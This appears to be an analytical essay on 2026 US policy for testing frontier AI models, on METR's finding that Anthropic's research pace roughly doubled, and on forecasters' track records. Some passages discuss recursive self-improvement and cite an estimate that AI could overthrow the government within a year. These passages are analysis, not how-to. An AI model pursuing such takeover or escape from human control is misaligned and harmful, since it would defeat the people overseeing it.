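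The order's section on testing ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The White House probably gave up little by including this clause. Just Security argues that the administration couldn't lawfully have created such a requirement without a law authorising it, and the order cites none. The clause also applies only to its own section, so it doesn't limit the government's other powers, including its control over exports.

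### European access and the June restrictions

The European Commission confirmed on 1 June, the day before the signing, that it had reached an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos, though the terms were not fully clear. The Commission wanted to understand the risks, and its powers to enforce the EU AI Act would not take effect for another two months. PPC Land (2026), relaying CNBC's reporting, says Anthropic had told the Commission that it needed permission from the US government, which generally opposed sharing the model with other governments. The Commission had already gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in May. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said Mythos was "not one off" and that a new wave of powerful models was coming.

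European access soon looked less secure. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, both released three days earlier. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), another company had apparently warned that foreign adversaries could bypass the models' limits on finding vulnerabilities. The American public also lost access, although the directive covered only foreign nationals.

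Two weeks later, the administration asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of approved partners at first. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI had planned an open launch but complied on 26 June. Hours later, Anthropic announced that it had approval for a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, as AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports.

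Neither restriction lasted long. *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the White House had cleared both models by 1 July, and Axios reported on 8 July that GPT-5.6 had approval for a broad launch. The delays were about 19 days for Anthropic's models and 12 for OpenAI's, both shorter than the order's 30 days. Officials made these decisions without the order's testing framework, which didn't exist yet.

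Critics on both left and right concluded that the voluntary scheme had become compulsory in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favours new technology, describes the June interventions as involuntary preapproval. OpenAI's change of plan is good evidence that companies found such requests hard to refuse. It is weaker evidence of a settled licensing system, because the government had intervened against only two companies, on different legal grounds, and both soon got approval.

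### A framework nobody can read

The administration finished its testing framework by the 1 August deadline and briefed companies on it three days later, but did not publish it. The order classifies the cyber benchmark but not the framework. An official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said the White House still didn't have to broadcast the framework to everyone. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework was expected to resemble evaluations already under way.

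Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while the government implemented the order.

The government has a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models on them, but hiding who takes part and what rules they follow is harder to justify. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' fear that the government was quietly deciding which companies would get a head start. By early September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the framework, and a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted it published (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). It was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions*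 (Conner, 2026) listed unknowns including which models the framework covered and whether it allowed sharing with foreign governments.

Companies have continued to submit models. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the government's review of the forthcoming Astra model a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Astra was the first model that OpenAI had rated at its "critical" level of cyber capability. Altman had reason to speak well of the review, because OpenAI still had to pass it. Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos in November, so the scheme hasn't stopped new releases. But without knowing the thresholds, outsiders can't tell which models it covers or whether the tests change anything.

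### Did the jump cause the order?

Officials said that Mythos Preview had prompted their work. Hassett called it "the first of them" and said his colleagues were working almost full time on a system for such models. The order's timing is consistent with this account, and so is its content, because it provides for testing the ability that Anthropic had warned about.

But some of the work had started earlier. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* describes a security framework that the White House was discussing in late April. One of the article's two sources said the framework was being developed before Mythos Preview. It would have required the Pentagon to test AI models that federal, state and local governments use. That plan is narrower than getting access to companies' models before release, so it shows that the White House was already interested in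 testing, but not that it was already preparing the June order.

Other parts of the response had precedents too. CAISI had been testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Biden's order had required developers to report the results of their own safety tests. According to Claims Journal, Mythos Preview led officials to accelerate "existing efforts". Most likely, the alarm determined when the government acted and made cyber risk its focus, while most of the methods came from earlier work. Without Mythos Preview, CAISI might well have signed up Google, Microsoft and xAI anyway. An early-access scheme run largely by the NSA would have been much less likely in mid-2026, because the president had ordered a legal campaign against state AI laws only six months before.

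The alarm over Mythos Preview explains much less about the order's limits. Nothing about the model's abilities suggested that 30 days was a better testing period than 90, or that open-weight models, which the early May draft had covered, needed no provisions. Those choices reflect industry's objections, Sacks's influence and the administration's worry about competition with China. CSIS concludes that concerns about the model changed the administration's overall approach very little, since the scheme was voluntary and most leading developers already shared models with CAISI. That was a fair reading of the order's text, but the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI later in June went well beyond the order.

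In the 1980s the political scientist John Kingdon developed a theory that applies to cases like this. He argued that governments change policy when three things that usually develop separately coincide: a problem that officials take seriously, a solution that specialists have already worked out, and favourable politics. Kingdon called this brief opportunity a *policy window*, and thought that people with a favoured solution often wait for a problem to attach it to. Thomas Birkland later studied *focusing events*, such as earthquakes and oil spills, that open these windows. Such events are sudden and fairly rare, they cause harm or reveal the possibility of it, and officials and the public learn of them at about the same time.

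Mythos Preview fits Kingdon's account well. The solutions were ready, and the new problem gave people inside the government who favoured testing a chance to promote them. The politics were only partly favourable, which would explain why the order nearly failed in May and came back with a shorter testing period. The case is less typical of Birkland's events, such as earthquakes, which do damage whether or not anyone announces them. Anthropic chose when to reveal its model and how to describe the danger, and the main evidence was what the model could do in tests. Kingdon's theory is easy to apply afterwards, since almost any new policy has a problem, a solution and some political support behind it. It would be more useful if it could have predicted in April which proposals would survive until June.

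### Alarm and measurement

Mythos Preview's measured lead was roughly seven months in cyber skills and only one or two in general ability, so officials concentrated on cyber skills, where the jump was largest. Practical evidence also suggested a large jump in these skills. According to Bailey, Mozilla reported fixing more Firefox security bugs in April, with Mythos Preview's help, than in the previous 15 months combined, though part of that increase must have come from a more intensive search.

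A government also has to consider how soon other models will reach the same level. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead in cyber skills, models on the old trend would have matched it in early November. If it was only one or two months ahead, they would have matched it by early June. The administration completed its framework in August, nearly four months after the announcement. That was about three months before other models would have caught up on the larger estimate, but about two months after on the smaller one. Someone who thought the jump was exaggerated therefore had more reason to hurry, because competitors would catch up sooner.

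The size of the jump matters more for deciding which models to test. Sacks said after the signing that the order was meant for models with a marked step up in cyber ability, like Mythos Preview, and not for incremental updates such as Opus 4.8. Suppose models become dangerous at a score of 100. One company goes from 90 to 105 in a single release, and another does so in five releases of 3 points each. Their final models are equally dangerous, but under Sacks's interpretation the second company might never face a review. The order's text refers to a threshold of ability, which would cover both.

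The alarm over Mythos Preview probably does explain why the order covers only cyber risk. The order's benchmark doesn't test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it might escape human control, although the *International AI Safety Report* treats both as serious risks. When OpenAI raised its rating for biological and chemical risk with o1 in 2024, the White House had no comparable reaction. A narrow order was also easier to defend against Sacks and his allies, so the limit may have suited both sides. CAISI's agreements with the companies cover national security risks more broadly, so the government has another way to examine the risks the order leaves out.

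The early concern about banks may have helped give the Treasury its leading role. CSIS thinks the role reflects the importance of the financial sector and Bessent's own activity that spring, and notes that much of the government's cyber expertise is elsewhere. Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by PPC Land, suggests another reason: the Treasury was one of the few departments whose cybersecurity staff had survived recent cuts. The federal agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity had lost a third of its workforce, according to the Brennan Center. Ferren also warns that finding vulnerabilities is often easier than fixing them. School districts and water plants struggle to install the patches they already have, and testing new models won't help them with that.

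### Acting on events, thresholds or harm

Visible events make action politically possible, which is the best argument for acting on them. The White House went from an announcement to a signed order in eight weeks, whereas the EU took a year after ChatGPT to agree on its AI Act and almost three more before it could enforce its rules for general-purpose models. An event can also reveal a danger that nobody had thought to write into a law.

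The main drawback is that the response depends on what happens to attract attention. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the result in June as a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. A danger that grows gradually may never attract enough attention to prompt a response. Companies also control much of the news about their own models. If the developer that publishes the most worrying results faces the most restrictions, others have a reason to publish less.

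A capability threshold set in advance avoids much of this, because it applies the same test to every company, whether or not a model makes headlines, and developers can prepare for it. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the June order, despite banning licensing, starts to build the government benchmark that a workable mandatory system would need to detect when a model has become dangerous.

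Such a threshold depends on accurate measurement. The margin of error for Mythos Preview on Anthropic's own index was more than six points wide, so a rule with a cut-off near its score could have covered the model or missed it by chance. Public cyber benchmarks also saturate within months. According to PPC Land, Vinh Nguyen, also of the Council on Foreign Relations, warns that a definition that is too narrow would let dangerous models through, while one that is too broad would overwhelm the few people qualified to test them. A model that looks harmless alone may also become a powerful hacking tool once someone connects it to other software, so the tests have to cover whole systems. A threshold therefore needs regular revision, which brings back some of the discretion it was meant to remove.

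Regulators who wait for evidence of harm would know which danger they were dealing with. Forecasts of harm can be badly wrong, and early rules can entrench the large companies that help write them. In spring 2026, the meagre results on curl and the lack of defenders in AISI's tests gave sceptics reasonable grounds to doubt the most dramatic claims about Mythos Preview.

But if the government waits for clear evidence, the first such evidence could be an attack on hospitals or payment systems. The government would then be starting work when attackers already had the tools. It took nearly four months to prepare a testing framework even while only selected partners had access to Mythos Preview. If the model's weights were public, officials couldn't withdraw it. Waiting is easiest to defend when harms start small and are easy to reverse, but cyber attacks on essential services are often severe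 from the start and hard to reverse.

Governments can combine these approaches, as the United States partly did by using an event to get a threshold written. This works only if officials rely on the threshold once they have it. Companies would need to know roughly where the threshold is, how long a decision will take and how to appeal, even if the test questions stay secret. Of these, the June order addresses only timing, and only in part, by limiting the government's early access to 30 days.

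## Anthropic's research speed in 2026 and warnings of a fast takeoff

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They thought AI's help with the research was probably the main reason.

This would differ from the Mythos Preview jump because the error in a forecast that missed it would keep growing. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a forecaster who ignored that jump would still be only 5.8 points too low two years later. If the old pace of 13.6 points a year doubled and the forecaster missed it, the forecast would be 27 points too low after two years. If better models also speed up the research that produces the next models, even a forecast that used the doubled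 pace would soon be too low.

### The slope-ratio test

In its system cards, Anthropic checks for a change of pace by dividing the recent rate of progress by the earlier one:

slope ratio = points a year after the break / points a year before the break

A ratio of 1 means the pace hasn't changed, and a ratio of 2 means it has doubled. The ratio depends on the date chosen for the break. For Mythos Preview, it was 1.86 with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and 4.28 with the break at Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

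The later break leaves only two models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, released two months apart. One extra point on Mythos Preview's score would add six points a year to the recent slope and about 0.4 to the ratio. The 95% interval for that score was 6.6 points wide, enough to move the ratio by almost three. Starting from Opus 4.5 adds a third model and more than doubles the period, so an extra point changes the ratio by only about 0.2. But three models are still too few to tell whether progress has sped up or jumped once.

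A single jump also produces a high ratio at first. The table compares a hypothetical 5.8-point jump just after the break with a true doubling of the pace. The recent slope runs from the break to the latest model.

| Months after the break | Ratio after one jump, same pace | Ratio after a doubling of the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 24 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

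After two months, a single harmless jump looks more alarming than a serious increase in pace. After six months the two look almost identical, and the ratio starts to distinguish them only after about a year. A ratio of 4.28 in April was therefore a good reason to keep measuring, but weak evidence of a faster pace. The models Anthropic released up to September looked like the result of a single jump.

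### Code, staff estimates and research

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that by May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI.

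Anthropic acknowledges that eight times as much code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. It also expected the true gain in March to be somewhat less than fourfold. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had used that survey to argue that the risk from automated research was very low, so doubts about staff estimates can weaken arguments that the risk is low as well as arguments for alarm.

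METR's *Notes* summarises an argument by Thomas Kwa that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise in code means coding agents alone have more than doubled what individual researchers get done. To illustrate, if useful output rose only with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times as much code would still double output.

Writing code is only part of research, though. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole job speeds up by

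1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which comes from computing. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes the coding eight times faster, the whole project goes 1.8 times faster. If coding takes 80% of the time, the project goes 3.3 times faster, and even instant coding couldn't make it more than five times faster. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

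Anthropic's essay also describes tests that are closer to research. In one, Claude rewrites a program that trains a small AI model to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. In another test, Claude agents studied how a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best achievable ones, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But humans had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

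Models' ability to choose what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models to suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. The models are improving at this kind of judgment, but the 64% doesn't show that they are better at it than the researchers, because it covers only moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

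Anthropic replies that most AI progress comes from trying many small improvements, which Claude already does well. On this view, research could speed up a lot even if people always had to choose the problems. That is plausible, but figures for code and productivity can't show how much faster the models are improving.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR tried to measure directly how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time positions. They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

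Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR got better access than it had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR saw benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had never released, and dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could first use it. METR didn't ask to try these models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how good they were.

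METR found that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR also drew on other evidence to judge that the overall pace was about twice the old one, and said that 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising.

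The 1.9 figure alone is consistent with a one-off jump. If Anthropic had kept its old pace all year except for one 5.8-point jump in the middle, a straight line fitted to evenly spaced scores from that year would be about 1.6 times as steep as the old trend, which is inside METR's interval. The unreleased models are better evidence of a lasting change, because they extend the record past Mythos Preview. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that a single step could fit the public models alone but not the full set. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI systems building their own successors.) A LessWrong reader had an AI model redraw METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted well (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*). That seems at least as likely as a smooth doubling, and it would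 mean the pace changed by less than the headline figure.

Part of the rise was probably also Anthropic catching up with the rest of the field. When METR included models from every developer, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, or that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models. Anthropic had also progressed fairly slowly before late 2025, and Opus 4.5 was about four points below the trend for the whole field on Epoch's public index. The field gains 14 points a year, so making up those four points in one year would make Anthropic's pace look about 1.3 times as fast as normal.

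*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace had doubled, AI alone would then have made it about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

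Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR said much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to verify. The public therefore has one benchmark series, with a wide range of possible slopes, and METR's assurance that the redacted evidence supports its conclusion. METR's independence makes that assurance quite credible. According to Mowshowitz, its team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, so it probably wasn't looking to confirm one.

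The evidence is also limited to tasks that can be clearly specified and graded. *Notes* describes METR's March finding that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written solutions that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests. A doubling on graded tasks could come with a smaller gain on work that is harder to judge.

### A threshold at two

Whether the pace has quite doubled matters under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Anthropic reaches this threshold when progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

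In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, according to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was accurate as a central estimate, but it hid how close to two Anthropic thought the speedup was.

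In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic stated in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged from METR's report that Anthropic had already met it. Plausible estimates run from 1.3 to 3, so nobody can say with much confidence whether the company is above or below the threshold of two.

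### What a fourfold productivity gain would mean

AI has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two to double the pace of progress. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, explains why with a simple model that Ryan Greenblatt helped to develop. Progress comes from more training compute and from more efficient methods, and researchers mainly improve the methods. With the rates given earlier for the whole industry, compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, doubling overall progress requires efficiency to improve m times as fast, where

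log 5 + m × log 6 = 2 × log 30

This gives m ≈ 2.9, close to Cotra's figure of 2.5 to 3.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that progress in efficiency rises with the square root of labour. Making that progress 2.9 times as fast would then require researchers to work about 2.9² = 8.4 times as fast. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and a faster pace uses them up sooner. Allowing for this and the other uncertainties, Cotra estimates that researchers would have to work roughly ten times as fast. Each would do everything faster, including thinking and reading, as if living through ten days for every day that passed outside. This is different from each researcher having the output of a ten-person team.

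In the same model, four times the labour would double the pace of progress in efficiency and make overall progress about 1.5 times as fast. If Anthropic's researchers had been working four times as fast in March, its models should have been improving noticeably faster by then or soon afterwards. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had forecast overall progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast for 2026, which in this model corresponds to researchers working about 1.7 to 2.5 times as fast.

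In October, Anthropic's staff estimated in informal Slack polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to the tenfold speed-up in her own calculation. But METR treated the polls, in which people voted with emoji, as very loose evidence. Cotra's calculation also assumes that AI has doubled the pace, so it can't confirm that doubling. And people may have answered about tasks they now do quickly, while the tenfold figure is for all their research work.

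### Whether the acceleration would continue

AI may not keep raising the pace of research, even if it has already doubled it. If each improvement in AI increases research effort by 80% but makes the next improvement 60% more work, each improvement takes 11% less time than the last, and the eleventh takes less than a third as long as the first. If effort rises by only 40% each time, each improvement takes 14% longer than the last, and the eleventh takes almost four times as long as the first. AI helps with the research in both cases, but progress accelerates only in the first.

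Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this feedback loop into three links and asks what METR's findings imply about each:

- Better models provide more research labour. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he used to, because labour seems to have grown so much during a year in which scores rose by only about two years' worth of normal progress.
- More labour increases total research effort. He thinks this link is only slightly stronger than before, because experiments still need compute.
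- More effort produces better models. He thinks this link is a bit stronger, since some of the recent speed-up apparently came from progress being easier than expected.

The main dispute is over how much research speed depends on compute. If extra researchers were almost useless without extra compute, Anthropic could hardly have doubled its pace unless its training compute had also grown faster. METR's findings count against that extreme view, though faster hiring or more compute for experiments could also have contributed to the speedup. The findings don't rule out the possibility that compute will limit research to several times today's pace. Some new methods may also work only with more compute, so developers couldn't discover them by running more small experiments.

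METR saw no significant bottleneck over the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks. *METR Time Horizons* adds to the doubt, because it predicts a slowdown once developers can no longer expand reinforcement learning so quickly. Davidson considers accelerating progress more likely than he did before, but far from inevitable.

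### The warnings

In a statement published on 28 July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) reports that the signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signers argued that AI could soon speed up AI research beyond what current safety measures and oversight can handle, according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*.

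The statement came out more than three months before METR's assessment. Many of the signers had used unreleased models and seen internal data, so their impressions deserve more weight than most people's, but outsiders couldn't check them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) linked the growing support for a slowdown to a summer of "extraordinary yet unsettling leaps in capabilities", which describes perceived jumps. But the signers' request doesn't depend on the pace having already changed. OpenAI's endorsement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, refers to acceleration that may come "at some point in the future". Asking for the means to slow down before the measurements are clear is reasonable, because building them takes years.

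Cotra's warning of 6 November depends much more on measurement. It starts from METR's estimate that the pace has doubled. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) within a year. Whether it compounds depends on the feedback loop, and nobody has measured that loop well enough to say whether the pace will keep rising.

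Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast guests had been among the sceptics in 2025, announced a week later that he had changed his mind over the previous three months. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites METR's finding and what he had seen of AI's progress in fields where a computer can check the answers. Applying that progress to AI research assumes that enough of the research can be checked in the same way. One reader replied that he used AI every day at work and saw nothing of the kind. Patel accepted in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that current models' limited ability to learn makes them less productive. The reader's experience and METR's finding can both be accurate, since an ordinary office job may involve far fewer tasks with clear answers than AI development does.

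Paul Christiano argued in 2018 for a gradual takeoff. He now gives a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI could be powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The two views are consistent, because progress can be gradual and still very fast. He based the probability on a concrete scenario and his own judgment, and no published trend leads to that figure.

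Anthropic's growing share of revenue explains one apparent sign of acceleration, the faster growth in total revenue at the leading AI companies. That total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026, according to Todd. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share rose, even without either company speeding up.

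On 27 November, Patel published a debate between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo. Erdil put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, notes that they agreed on more than he had expected, including that even Erdil's estimate of about 20% is high enough to require a serious plan.

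METR's measurement is consistent with both forecasts, because a pace that has doubled once could stay there or keep rising. If Kokotajlo is right, the slope ratio should climb well above two during 2027. If it stays near two or falls, Erdil's later date becomes more likely. People outside Anthropic may learn which is happening late, because the earliest evidence would come from the scores of models Anthropic hasn't released.

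## Forecasters' record on benchmarks and on mathematics

Nobody can score Kokotajlo's or Erdil's forecast yet, but the dates of many shorter-range AI forecasts have passed. Some fail because the forecaster ignored a steady trend or overreacted to a striking event. Others fail because the forecaster followed the trend correctly but misjudged how much ability a particular achievement would take. Between 2022 and 2026, most of the errors came from expecting too little progress.

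### Forecasts made before ChatGPT

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT's release. It asked 169 people about threats to humanity. Some were specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and the others were superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests about world politics. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities each group had given to AI achievements that later occurred.

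| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

No single row shows that the experts were wrong, because an event with a 25% chance should happen a quarter of the time. But all four events happened. The chance of that can't be higher than the chance of the least likely event, so it was at most 8.6% by the experts' figures and 2.3% by the superforecasters'. If the events were independent, it would be about 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters, but assuming independence is too harsh because one period of fast progress could produce all four.

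The participants overestimated progress in two other technologies, so they weren't cautious about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

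Across all 38 questions, individual participants did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. They also did no better than a formula that assumed no change, so the first result doesn't necessarily mean that people ignore trends. Both formulas benefited from questions about rare events that didn't happen and quantities that hardly moved, so their success doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted the AI results.

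Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate overall, despite the gap on AI. Accuracy also had no clear relationship with how likely forecasters thought a catastrophe was by 2100, so readers can't use the scores to decide whose long-range warnings to trust.

### A survey of people who follow AI closely

Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast that year's AI progress in a survey by AI Digest, a publication that explains AI developments. Their benchmark forecasts were much more accurate than those of the tournament's participants, according to an analysis by Epoch AI and the organisers. The second column gives the best score when the survey opened and, where it changed, the score after OpenAI announced o3.

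| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human expert baseline) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

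Two of the five forecasts were almost exact. Epoch described the OSWorld forecast as fairly close based on a result of 66.3%, but against the corrected result, the forecast was off by nearly 13 points. The Cybench forecast was off by 20 points. Some respondents had reasoned that the test was hard without looking at how fast scores were rising. Others expected companies to avoid publishing results that would make their models look dangerous.

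Respondents were less accurate about AI's effects outside the tests. They expected the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of this error came from the survey, which gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. The true figure in December 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated figure explains roughly two fifths of the error, and faster growth than respondents expected explains the rest.

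They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, and OpenAI did raise it. Many doubted that a model could invent a truly new threat. But the rating would also rise if a model could give meaningful help to someone with basic training, and they underestimated how close models were to that threshold. They overestimated public concern about AI.

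AI Digest found its survey respondents mainly through X and its newsletter. Nearly three quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The difference between their results and the tournament's doesn't show that AI enthusiasts are better forecasters, because the survey's respondents had an easier task. They were forecasting one year ahead, while the tournament's participants were forecasting two or three years ahead, before ChatGPT was released. Of the 413 people on the survey's leaderboard, 275 also had a large hint, because they answered after OpenAI had announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%.

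It is fairer to compare respondents within the survey. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, AI Futures Project says the accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest that AI is on track for human level in 2030, the respondents' median. But the scores are weak evidence for either date if both groups predicted them equally well.

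### The same experts, nine months later

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys more than 300 experts, about 60 superforecasters and a sample of the American public. In mid-2025 and in April and May 2026, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9.

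Expectations rose slightly, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The average answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, and from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than that.

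The level that superforecasters most often thought likeliest changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026. This looks more dramatic than the change in the average of the same answers, which moved by less than half a level but came close to a boundary between categories.

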